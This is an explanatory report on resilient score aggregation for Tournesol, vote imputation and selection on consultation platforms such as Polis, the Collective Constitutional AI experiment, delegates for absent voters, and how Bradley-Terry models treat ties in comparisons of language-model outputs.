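In the four-item example, both halves have a gap of 0.67 between items 2 and 3 after the first step, so all the ratios are 1 and nobody's scores need stretching. The first half's scores on those two items are 0.33 higher than the second half's. Each voter averages over everyone, including the people who share their scale, so the first half moves down by 0.17 and the second half moves up by 0.17. The two halves now agree on both shared items, and the spacing of all four is correct.

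The second and third steps need an average, because a median of the suggestions would not generally produce one common scale. An ordinary average is not resilient, so Allouah and colleagues designed a replacement. It pulls any suggestion beyond a maximum distance from the regularized median back to that distance, then averages the results. The maximum distance grows in proportion to the number of suggestions, so it limits everyone's influence when there are few voters, but with enough voters it no longer affects any honest suggestion and the result is the exact mean.

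One voter can affect a score through the scales, the shifts and the final median. Mehestan uses a limit of L/7 in each of these calculations so that the combined effect stays within L. Allouah and colleagues prove that the algorithm is resilient and has sparse unanimity when the number of raters per item is at least

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²

where the gaps are the differences between items in the shared view, leaving out ties. In the example the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1. With L = 0.1, the formula requires 80 × 16 = 1,280 raters for each item. The proof covers the worst case, and working through the steps shows that 200 voters are enough here, with 100 of them on items 1 and 4. Halving L doubles N₀, so stronger protection demands more participation. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

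### Tests with simulated voters

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items. All honest voters shared one set of true scores, but each used a random personal scale and scored only a small random share of the items. To imitate people who choose what they judge, the researchers removed the scores that half of the voters gave to the best 20% of items and the scores that the other half gave to the worst 20%. They measured success by the correlation between the results and the true scores.

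The plain median failed to recover the true scores. Rescaling each voter's scores separately before taking the median also fell short, even when voters scored more items. Mehestan recovered the true scores well once there were enough scores to work with. With the fewest scores, it did worse than separate rescaling, because too few voters had scored the same items for it to put their scores on a common scale.

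Its advantage was greatest when each voter saw only the top or bottom 60% of the items, or when a few items were far better or worse than the rest. When the software rescales a voter's scores to run from 0 to 1, such an outlier squeezes the other scores together, and only a comparison with other voters can undo this.

The researchers then added dishonest voters, who scored every item and all submitted the same random scores. Honest voters scored about 8% of the items, or 24 each, so a dishonest voter gave more than twelve times as many scores. If a tenth of the 150 voters were dishonest, each item would have 15 dishonest scores and about 11 honest ones. Mehestan with L = 0.1 was less affected than a version with no limit, in which dishonest voters could distort the common scale. Without dishonest voters, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly.

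That last result is hard to reconcile with the published formula. Items had about 12 raters on average, so a limit of 0.1/7 per rater would keep the typical item's score below 0.18 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Most scores would depend mainly on how many people had rated the item. The result would make sense if the simulation used a limit of 0.1 instead of 0.1/7 in the last step.

The simulations also left out honest disagreement, which is normal on a site about what people ought to watch, and their voters overlapped far more than Tournesol's do. If average contributors chose 40 of 27,000 videos at random, only about one pair in 17 would share even one video, and Mehestan requires two. Real contributors probably overlap more, since they tend to judge popular videos and some judge far more videos than average. Even so, the condition that every two voters be comparable is unrealistic for Tournesol.

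### What the limit costs

The regularized median limits a lone expert as much as a lone attacker. If three specialists give an obscure lecture 10 and L is 1, its score is 3. If they give a dangerous video −10, its score is −3, so the limit weakens warnings as much as praise. Under Mehestan's published formula with L = 0.1, ten people who put an item at 1 on the common scale raise its score to only 0.14, and raising it to 1 would take 70.

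Below the cap, the result also depends only on how many people rate an item, not on how highly they rate it. With L = 1, five scores of 6 and five scores of 10 both give a result of 5, while six scores of 6 give a result of 6, which beats five scores of 10. An item's rank then depends on how many people happened to see it, which favours popular items over good ones that few people know.

Mehestan's first step sets each voter's lowest score to 0, and the penalty pulls scores towards 0, so an item that nobody has judged ends up near the bottom of the common scale. In the four-item example, it would fall between the two worst items. A site that wanted to treat unjudged items as average would have to change the point the penalty pulls scores towards.

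Sparse unanimity is also a weak guarantee, since a single dissenter makes it inapplicable. Allouah and colleagues consider a stronger one, sparse majority, under which a rule would recover any view shared by most of the sufficiently active voters. They conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can provide it.

The median's failure suggests why. If 1,001 voters hold one view and 1,000 hold the opposite view, one person changing sides reverses the majority, but resilience allows the scores to move by at most 2L. A rule might still report a narrow majority's view with tiny differences between the scores, so this is not a proof. When all raters of a single item use the same scale, the regularized median recovers the majority's score once the majority is large enough. Finding a common scale is harder. Mehestan averages everyone's suggestions, so a minority with different views can distort the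 scale used to interpret the majority's scores.

### How Tournesol has changed

In 2021, Tournesol calculated all personal and public scores together by minimising a single formula. Beylerian and colleagues describe a later system with separate stages. It first sets each contributor's voting power. A statistical model related to Bradley-Terry then turns each person's comparisons into personal scores, an adaptation of Mehestan puts these on a common scale, and a final stage combines them.

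The first stage is necessary because Lipschitz resilience limits how far one account can move a score, but one person may open many accounts. Ten accounts can move a score up to ten times as far, and on X they cost an attacker about $30. Tournesol bases each contributor's voting power on whether their email provider makes it hard to open fake accounts and on how much other trusted contributors trust them. The limit shrinks in proportion to voting power, so a contributor with half a vote can move a score by at most L/2.

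The newer system also accounts for the uncertainty in each personal score. Someone who has compared a video only once has given little evidence about where it belongs on their scale. Allouah and colleagues extend the regularized median by replacing the distance to the voter's score with the average distance over all the scores the voter might plausibly hold. The voter then pulls weakly on the result when it is within that range, and with full force when it is far outside.

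In November 2026, Bonnet-Weill and colleagues wrote that Tournesol uses Lipschitz resilience in its recommendations. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, some of whom belong to the Tournesol association, address the shortage of judgments in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026). Comparing two videos takes more effort than rating one, so a site that asks only for comparisons collects fewer judgments. The paper proposes a model that learns from both comparisons and ratings. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose score it estimates from the data.

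In this model, adding, removing or changing one judgment can move the scores by only a limited amount, provided that judgments have a maximum size. The limit applies to each judgment, so someone who makes a hundred judgments can move the scores up to a hundred times as far as someone who makes one. Pulling the scores more strongly towards zero tightens the limit but makes them fit the data less well. In simulations with a fixed budget, a mixture of ratings and comparisons did better than either one alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items.

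## Predicting the votes people did not cast in online consultations

Tournesol's contributors choose which videos to compare, but in online consultations, where participants vote on one another's statements, the software usually chooses which statements each person sees. A large consultation collects hundreds or thousands of statements, so each participant votes on only a fraction of them. Some platforms estimate the missing votes, which is called imputation.

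Polis, an open-source program that dates from 2012, is one of the best-known platforms of this kind. Participants write short statements, and Polis shows them other people's statements one at a time. They can agree, disagree or pass. Taiwan used it in 2015 to help draft rules for the taxi service Uber. Participants submitted 197 statements, and the average person voted on 10.57 of them, or about 5%, according to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022).

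Coverage varies widely between consultations. The table uses totals from *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026). That paper's figures for the Uber consultation imply 13% coverage, so the two papers evidently counted votes or participants differently. Make.org is another consultation platform.

| Consultation | Participants | Statements | Votes per person | Share of statements |
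|---|---|---|---|---|
| German taxation (Make.org) | 1,050 | 25 | 15 | 62% |
| Uber in Taiwan (Polis) | 1,921 | 197 | 26 | 13% |
| Austrian energy policy (Polis) | 1,756 | 1,039 | 76 | 7% |
| French healthcare (Make.org) | 25,058 | 1,331 | 9 | 0.7% |
| Future of Europe (Make.org) | 54,421 | 4,366 | 16 | 0.4% |

### Passes and unseen statements in Polis

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the program codes an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant has not seen a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average of other people's votes on it. Suppose 60 people agree with a statement, 20 disagree and 20 pass. The average is 0.4, so Polis records someone who never saw the statement as more favourable to it than someone who read it and passed.

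Polis uses the completed table to place participants on a two-dimensional map and sort them into two to five opinion groups. The averages that fill the gaps contain no information about the individual, so people with few votes end up near the centre of the map and look like moderates. Polis therefore leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes. *Minimum Voting Threshold*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, calls this cutoff a "magic number". In the Uber consultation, 1,238 of nearly 2,000 participants remained after Polis applied the cutoff and moderators removed about half the statements.

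The program also moves the remaining participants away from the centre by multiplying each person's distance from it by √(C/c), where C is the number of statements and c is the number that the person voted on. This doubles the distance for someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements.

To find common ground, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement:

(1 + number who agree)/(2 + number who agree, disagree or pass)

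This is a soft quorum that adds two ghost votes, one of them an agreement. The calculation leaves out people who never saw the statement, but a pass lowers the share just as much as a disagreement does. In the example above, if all the voters belong to one group, the share is 61/102, or 60%. Leaving out the passes would raise it to 61/82, or 74%.

Polis then multiplies the shares of each group that agree to get a score called group-aware consensus. If 90% of one group and 80% of another agree, the score is 0.72. If 100% of one group and 30% of the other agree, the score is only 0.30, so a large majority cannot outvote a smaller group that objects.

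Polis thus treats a pass as a neutral opinion on the map but as a failure to agree in the consensus score. Some of Polis's material does not distinguish passes from unseen statements. For example, the Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* shows every vote in a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and marks both passes and unseen statements in yellow.

### How Polis decides what people see

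Polis picks each statement at random, but with unequal chances. Small and colleagues give the weight as

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

P(agree) and P(pass) are the estimated shares of voters who agree and pass. E measures how much the statement helps place people on the map, and N is the number of votes it has received. The last factor, which helps new statements get noticed, is 9 for a statement with no votes, 2 after 15 votes and close to 1 after 40.

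Suppose two statements have 100 votes each and the same E. The first has 80 agreements and 5 passes, and the second has 40 agreements and 40 passes. Polis is about ten times as likely to show the first one to the next participant. Statements that people like therefore collect more votes, and a statement that gets a poor response from its first few voters has fewer chances to recover.

When many people pass on a statement, it may be unclear or irrelevant. But the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions a debate about whether people also pass on experts' statements because the language is technical. If they do, Polis shows those statements to fewer people, including fewer of the people who could judge them.

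Timing makes coverage more uneven because people who arrive early do not see later statements unless they return, so early statements collect more votes. Small and colleagues call their correction for missing votes "somewhat ad hoc" and acknowledge that statements' unequal chances of being shown violate its assumptions. An analyst could in principle correct for those chances, because they depend on recorded votes. Correcting for people who leave early is harder, because the records do not show why they stopped.

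### Collective Constitutional AI

Votes on Polis have also helped to train a language model. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model learns from a constitution, a written list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write a constitution.

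The participants were 1,002 US adults who had heard of generative AI, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. Each had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable proposals. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, although the paper gives the average as 34. Thirty-eight votes would cover 14% of the 275 statements.

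Polis divided the participants into two groups. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. After merging similar statements, they had a constitution of 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023).

The option to pass was labelled "Pass / Unsure", and choosing it lowered a statement's consensus score. For example, if 80% of each group agreed with a statement, 5% disagreed and 15% passed, the score would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the statement would miss the cutoff. If passes were excluded, agreement would be 94% in each group and the score would be 0.89. Yet when Huang and colleagues measured how divisive the statements were, they interpreted passes as neutrality or indecision. Adjusting that measure for passes lowered its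 median only from 0.25 to 0.23, so passes were probably uncommon on most statements. They could still have affected whether statements near the cutoff went into the constitution.

The selection rule set no minimum number of votes. Under Polis's formula, a statement could qualify with five votes from each group if all ten people agreed, because (6/7)² is 0.73. The average statement had about 139 votes, so this could have mattered only for statements submitted late.

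Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and was about as capable as the other. This comparison tested the finished constitution, so it cannot show whether treating passes differently would have represented the participants better.

### Accurate predictions that erase a consensus

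Polis fills in missing votes with averages to draw its map. Other systems predict how each person would have voted. Remesh, a commercial platform, does this by combining a language model's representation of each statement with patterns in the votes. Platforms can use the predictions to identify groups, select statements and write summaries for decision-makers.

A method can predict most individuals' votes correctly and still be wrong about the group. Suppose two groups of ten people have not voted on a statement, and eight people in each group would agree with it. Two methods each predict 15 of the 20 votes correctly.

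| | True opinions | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: agree | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Group B: agree | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 55% | 75% |
| Correct predictions | | 75% | 75% |

Method 1 predicts every vote in group A correctly but turns five of group B's agreements into disagreements, so a statement that both groups support appears to divide them. Method 2 makes two mistakes in group A, which cancel out, and three in group B, of which two cancel out, so the statement still appears to have both groups' support.

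Researchers often use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates among people who agree and people who disagree. This makes the comparison worse, because Method 1, which destroys the consensus, gets the higher score. Method 1 is right about 11 of the 16 people who agree and all four who disagree, so its balanced accuracy is 84%. Method 2 is right about 13 of the 16 and two of the four, which gives 66%.

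Predicting the most likely vote for each person can also create a false consensus. If 70% of people agree with a statement and a method cannot distinguish them from the rest, its best guess for each person is "agree". These predictions are right 70% of the time, but they show unanimous approval. Filling the gaps with an average, as Polis does, preserves the approval rate but hides the differences between individuals.

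### Fourteen consultations and three collective measures

Lequeu and colleagues tested how often such distortions occur in real data. They used seven consultations from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org. The Make.org data alone contain over a million votes from almost 90,000 people, in 22 languages. The researchers discarded neutral votes, trained each method on 70% of the remaining votes, tuned it on 15% and tested it on the last 15%. They compared several kinds of method:

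- Collaborative filtering predicts a vote from people with similar voting records, or from statements that attracted similar votes.
- Nearest-neighbour methods find the statement with the most similar wording that the person has voted on, and repeat that vote.
- Factorization machines learn a set of coordinates for each person and statement from the votes. A variant called STUMP also uses the statements' wording.
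- SBGCL, a neural network, treats votes as positive and negative links between people and statements.
- A language model, Qwen3-8B, reads a person's earlier votes and predicts the next one. The researchers ran it on only three consultations, because the largest would have required about 250 million predictions.

They measured balanced accuracy and three properties of the collective result. For approval rates, they calculated a 95% Wilson interval around each statement's real approval rate, then checked whether the rate stayed within it after the method filled in the missing votes. For instance, if 40 of 50 real voters agree, the rate should stay between 67% and 89%.

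For group consensus, they compared each group's predicted approval of a statement with its approval in the test votes and recorded the largest error for any group. For communities, they sorted people with at least ten votes into clusters before and after filling in the table. A score of 100 means the two sets of clusters are identical, and a score near 0 means they match no better than chance.

| Measure | Result | Variation explained by balanced accuracy (R²) |
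|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | no method kept 95% of statements within the interval on any dataset | 5% |
| Group consensus | best method's average error: 21.7 percentage points | 13%, for political groups |
| Communities | best method's average score: 22.9 out of 100 | 14% |

Balanced accuracy is a poor guide to whether a method preserves the collective results. SBGCL had the highest balanced accuracy but ranked fifth on approval rates and communities, and sixth on group consensus. Lequeu and colleagues consider the STUMP methods the best compromise because these methods were almost as accurate as SBGCL and distorted the collective results less.

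When the researchers raised the number of known votes per person from one to 16 or more, accuracy and group consensus improved, but approval rates and communities hardly changed. They conclude that some of the failures come from the methods themselves and not from a shortage of data. Their model selection may have contributed, since they kept the version of each trained model with the highest balanced accuracy.

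Some of the error in group consensus may be noise. The researchers could calculate this error for demographic groups in only three consultations. In two of these, the average statement had about six votes, so a 15% test sample would contain about one vote per statement. Estimates of approval within a group are very uncertain with so few votes.

The tests may also overstate or understate a method's accuracy, because they use only votes that people chose to cast. If people tend to skip statements they dislike, a method that predicts the cast votes well may predict the missing ones poorly. A method that correctly predicted more opposition among non-voters would fail the approval-rate test, because that test assumes that people who voted on a statement resemble those who did not.

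Finding where groups agree may not require predicting individual votes. Blair, de Raaij and Procaccia (2026) propose two measures of agreement across divides and estimate them from incomplete votes. In their experiments on real data, the measures were stable even with the low coverage typical of consultation platforms.

### Guarantees without prediction

Another way to avoid predictions is to choose more carefully which questions to ask. Halpern and colleagues study how to select a short list of statements that represents the participants. Listing the most popular statements does not achieve this, because if 51% of people agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, the whole list comes from the first set.

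They therefore require justified representation. If a platform selects k statements for n people, any group of at least n/k people who all agree with some statement must include someone who agrees with at least one selected statement. With 1,000 people and ten selected statements, this applies to every such group of 100 or more.

Checking this condition requires knowing which statements the same people support. Suppose half the participants agree only with statement 1, and the other half agree with both statements 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% support, but a list of two must include statement 1, or half the participants will agree with nothing on it. The platform can tell the three apart only if it shows some people at least two of them. If these statements are among 1,000 others that nobody supports, there are about half a million pairs to check.

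If a platform must decide in advance which statements to show together, the number of questions it needs grows at least as fast as the square of the number of statements. For some longer lists, Halpern and colleagues prove that it grows at least as fast as the eleventh power. A platform can ask far fewer questions by adapting them to earlier votes. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary list and shows new participants the current list together with some other statements. It replaces a statement when the votes show that another would add more representation. The number of participants it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

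Tests of the approach used 13 Polis datasets and lists of five, seven and ten statements. Each simulated participant voted on 20 statements, which was 65% of the total in the smallest consultation and 1% in the largest. A refined version of the algorithm met a standard stricter than justified representation in 83% of cases. Selecting the most popular statements met it in 62% of cases, even with access to every vote.

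In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) instead aim to maximise the number of people who agree with at least one selected statement. Adaptive questioning again reduces the number of questions required, from roughly the square of the number of statements to little more than the number of statements. One of their algorithms repeatedly adds the statement that would satisfy the most people who do not yet agree with any selected statement.

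The formal guarantees still require a very large number of questions. In one example, guaranteeing a list of eight chosen from 1,000 statements takes 432,920 questions, about as many as asking 433 people to vote on every statement. A different algorithm, which lets organisers set quotas for categories of statement, would require almost a trillion. In tests on Polis data, however, asking each person about 20 statements achieved roughly 85% to 95% of the score possible with complete information. If people gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, this fell to between 70% and 80%.

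Both teams had to fill in the missing Polis votes artificially before running these tests. Lequeu and colleagues' results suggest that such data may misrepresent real opinion, so the tests are weaker evidence than the proofs. But the proofs assume that each new participant is a random member of the population, so their guarantees don't cover people who stay away because of their views. Halpern and colleagues also assume that people approve or disapprove of every statement they see and never pass. The guarantee also fails for statements that arrive too late to collect enough votes, which a submission deadline would prevent.

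### Software delegates for absent voters

When the same people vote repeatedly, their earlier votes can help predict how they would have voted in decisions they missed. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, propose training a separate software delegate for each person. They study perpetual voting, in which a group makes a series of decisions and the voting rule gives more weight to people who have often lost.

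Absences can distort such rules. Under one of them, Perpetual Consensus, everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each round, but the people who approved the winning option also share a deduction from their weights. If the rule treats absent people as approving nothing, they gain weight each round without any deduction. Someone who misses the first five rounds then returns with a weight of 6 and has too much influence.

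A delegate avoids this by voting in the person's place. It describes each option by features such as cost and feasibility, and estimates from past votes how much the person cares about each feature. It also estimates how attractive an option must be for the person to approve it.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with five options, 50 rounds and 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority. Under Perpetual Consensus and a similar rule, absences made influence less equal and lengthened the periods in which a voter approved none of the winning options. Delegates brought both measures close to their levels under full turnout and kept them fairly stable until people missed more than half the rounds, which left the delegates too few votes to learn from.

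Even with delegates, voters under the same two rules were slightly less likely to get their proportional share of decisions than under full turnout. Shah and colleagues also checked whether delegates changed the winning options, but they counted a result as preserved if it matched the outcome under either full or partial turnout. This test is lenient because those two outcomes can differ.

The simulations also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The artificial voters chose by the same kind of formula that the delegates had to learn, and their preferences never changed. Voters in both groups were equally likely to be absent, whatever their opinions, so the votes were missing completely at random.

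Lequeu and colleagues raise a more basic objection about consultations, which is that predicted votes attribute views to people who never expressed them. They argue that prediction cannot replace real participation. Shah and colleagues address the opposite worry, arguing that treating absence as consent is unfair to people who miss a vote because of illness or an emergency. The delegates they propose are also easier to defend than filling in a consultation's missing votes, because each delegate learns from one person's own record and participants could choose whether to use one.

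A delegate that predicts a person's opinions perfectly can still act against their wishes, because not voting may itself be a choice. Opponents of a referendum proposal may stay at home to keep turnout below a participation quorum. If delegates correctly predict their opposition and vote "no" on their behalf, those votes could meet the quorum and let the proposal pass.

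## Ties and forced choices in comparisons of model outputs

Participants in a Polis consultation can pass on a statement, but many datasets require people who compare language-model outputs to name the better answer. When annotators can call a tie, developers often discard the ties before training. Forcing a choice and discarding ties both change the scores that a Bradley-Terry model learns, by an amount that depends on what people mean by a tie.

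### What annotators may answer

*IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, uses a forced choice. Annotators saw five answers to each prompt and had to select the one they preferred overall, even if they liked two equally. The researchers later converted the annotations into pairs. Choosing one answer out of five shows which answer is preferred in the four pairs that include the winner, but not in the other six.

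A forced choice also does not record the annotator's reasons. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a tired user who asks for health advice. One answer may be more accurate and another more reassuring, and the annotator's choice does not show how they weighed the two. A tie button would only partly help, since being torn between two answers differs from finding them equally good.

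Some datasets record the strength of a preference. Annotators for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) marked each preference as strong or weak, and many people judged each pair. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal information, using a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Other projects allow ties but don't record strength. The human annotators for *TaP* (2025) chose between a win for A, a win for B and a tie.

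On Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad" among 1.8 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. There is no option for "I can't tell", so a visitor who can't decide may call a tie or leave without voting. If they leave, the vote log has no record of their indecision.

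Researchers do not always distinguish ties from abstentions. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, calls ties "abstentions". *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that a tie also differs from disagreement. Under a forced choice, either shared indifference or strong opposing preferences can produce an even split.

"Both are bad" is a third kind of judgment because it compares the answers with a standard instead of with each other, and that standard can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the share of "both are bad" votes on pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed level. The same voters became harsher over time, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change. Merging ties with "both are bad" votes therefore makes old models appear to drift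 towards equality. If the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes and each undecided vote counts as half a win for both sides, its score falls from about 61% to 58% when the share of decisive votes falls from 64% to 50%.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a "both are bad" vote because it uses only the differences between scores. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) solves this with a "grounded" model that also uses the level of the scores, so two low scores make a "both are bad" vote more likely.

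### What happens to the undecided answers

Developers most often discard ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models, who trained on pairs where annotators had rated one answer "significantly better or better" and discarded pairs with similar answers. The developers of another model, Qwen2, avoided close pairs by generating several answers to each prompt, scoring them with a reward model, and keeping only the best and the worst.

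Filtering can remove most of a dataset. For *MER 2026* (2026), three annotators judged each of 1,000 pairs of descriptions of the emotions in a video, and could call a tie. The researchers removed the 620 pairs on which the annotators reached no consensus, then removed the only tie among the rest as ambiguous, which left 379 pairs. Some of the 620 may have been close pairs on which one annotator called a tie and another did not.

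The memory study collected 821 usable judgments, of which 148 were ties. The researchers used only the 291 in which someone had found one answer much better. When ten participants repeated some judgments three days later, they chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases where they had first reported a strong preference, but in only 17 of 29 where it had been slight. That is a reasonable argument for giving slight preferences less weight, though with so few repeats the difference could be due to chance. Discarding slight preferences also makes the test easier. The reward model predicted 72.8% of choices correctly, but it was tested only on the strong preferences, which were about a third of the judgments.

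### Two ways to add ties to the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model has no term for ties, which is a serious omission for arena data. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares 30 versions of models, with and without ties, using 1.37 million Arena comparisons, of which 20.4% were ties. Two extensions of Bradley-Terry that add ties, both from around 1970, are still standard.

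Rao and Kupper started from the limits of perception. In their model, a judge perceives the difference between two items with some random error, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold. If d is the score of item i minus the score of item j, then

P(i wins) = 1/(1 + ν × exp(−d))

P(j wins) = 1/(1 + ν × exp(d))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The tie parameter ν is exp(α), where α is the threshold. With ν = 1 the threshold is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

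Suppose ν is 3. When two answers have equal scores, each wins with a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, so they tie half the time. When the first answer leads by 1, it wins with a probability of 1/(1 + 3 × 0.368), or 47.5%, and loses with a probability of 1/(1 + 3 × 2.718), or 10.9%. The probability of a tie is then 41.5%. New training methods still use this formula. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applies it to a tournament between a language model's moral arguments, because the tournament produces ties.

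Davidson began with a principle from the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two options should not depend on what else a person may choose. Adding a tie button should then take votes from both answers in the same proportion. Davidson also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which gives

P(i wins) : P(j wins) : P(tie) = exp(r_i) : exp(r_j) : 2ν × exp((r_i + r_j)/2)

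where r_i and r_j are the scores. With ν = 1, equal answers again tie half the time. In this case the model behaves like two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, each with half the score gap, in which an answer wins only if it wins both.

| Score gap | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3: win / tie / loss | Davidson, ν = 1: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% |
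| 2 | 71.1% / 24.6% / 4.3% | 53.4% / 39.3% / 7.2% |
| 3 | 87.0% / 11.4% / 1.6% | 66.8% / 29.8% / 3.3% |

In both models, ties are most common between equally strong answers, but the models differ in how a tie option affects each answer's share of the wins. Without a tie option, an answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time. When ties are allowed, it still wins 73% of the comparisons that do not end in a tie under Davidson's model, but 81% under Rao and Kupper's, because the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker answer's wins. A researcher could test which model fits better by giving a random half of the annotators a tie button.

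### What forcing a choice does to the scores

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that forced choices make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose people's real judgments follow the Rao-Kupper model, but the dataset has no tie option, and people who would have called a tie pick an answer at random. In the example with a gap of 1, the better answer is chosen by the 47.5% who prefer it and half of the 41.5% who would have called a tie, or 68.3% in total. A developer who fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to these choices would estimate a gap of only 0.77.

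In general, if the true gap is Δ, the learned gap is

Δ + ln((2ν + (1 + ν²) × exp(−Δ))/(1 + ν² + 2ν × exp(−Δ)))

The second term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it pulls the gap towards zero. With ν = 3, it shrinks very small gaps by a quarter, and it never shrinks any gap by more than 0.51. A true gap of 2 becomes 1.61, and a gap of 4 becomes 3.51.

Forced choices shrink the estimated gaps between outputs unevenly. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 4, but the forced choices imply gaps of 1.61, 1.61 and 3.51. No set of scores fits all three, because 1.61 + 1.61 is only 3.22. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would do little damage, because developers could compensate by adjusting how strongly the reward influences training.

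The result assumes that people choose at random when they would otherwise call a tie. In Rao and Kupper's model, a judge who calls a tie has still perceived a small difference. If people who must choose go by that difference, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and there is no distortion. Actual behaviour probably lies between these two cases. People may also settle close calls by habit, for example by favouring the longer answer, and then the reward model learns the habit.

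Liu and colleagues argue that near-ties are common in forced-choice data, citing earlier work in which ten reward models scored an Anthropic dataset. In one example, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user wants to do, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The average gap between the answers' scores was 0.0027, yet the dataset records the first as the winner. Liu and colleagues propose subtracting the resulting distortion during training. In their experiments, models trained with ties did better than models trained without them, but language models had supplied the tie labels because suitable human data were scarce.

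### Dropping, halving or modelling ties

An analyst whose data include ties can drop them, count each as half a win for each side, or fit a model that includes them. The table shows how each approach affects the estimate of a true gap of 1, given enough data and the tie parameters above.

| Treatment of ties | Estimated gap if people follow Rao-Kupper | Estimated gap if people follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
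| Drop them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Count them as half wins | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Fit the matching model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Counting ties as half wins has the same effect as breaking them with a coin toss, so it shrinks the estimated gap under both Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's. Dropping ties doesn't distort the gap under Davidson's model, but exaggerates it by almost half under Rao and Kupper's.

Davidson's model also credits each item with half a win per tie. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain that fitting it requires only each item's wins plus half its ties, together with the total number of ties. The total shows how readily people call ties, and the model uses it to undo the shrinkage. If every pair of items is compared equally often, the ranking is the same as in a league that awards two points for a win and one for a tie.

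How ties are counted can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model has 20 wins, 78 ties and 2 losses, and another has 70 wins and 30 losses. If a win earns two points and a tie earns one, the second model leads by 140 points to 118. If ties are dropped, the first model leads, with wins in 91% of its remaining comparisons against 70% for the second.

Real votes show how much a finding can depend on this choice. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests whether comparisons between related models are more one-sided than their Bradley-Terry scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The table gives the factor, relative to unrelated models, by which the score gap would have to grow to match the votes. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70%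 to 76%.

| Relationship between the two models | Ties dropped | Ties as half wins | Davidson model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The effect appears however ties are treated, but for different versions of a model it is nearly twice as large when ties are dropped as when they count as half wins. The Davidson column counts "both are bad" votes as ties, and excluding them raises its first figure from 1.21 to 1.43. Bakshi and colleagues also built a correction that lets related models differ both in how often they tie and in how one-sided their other votes are. Nearly all of its improvement in predicting new votes came from letting tie rates differ.

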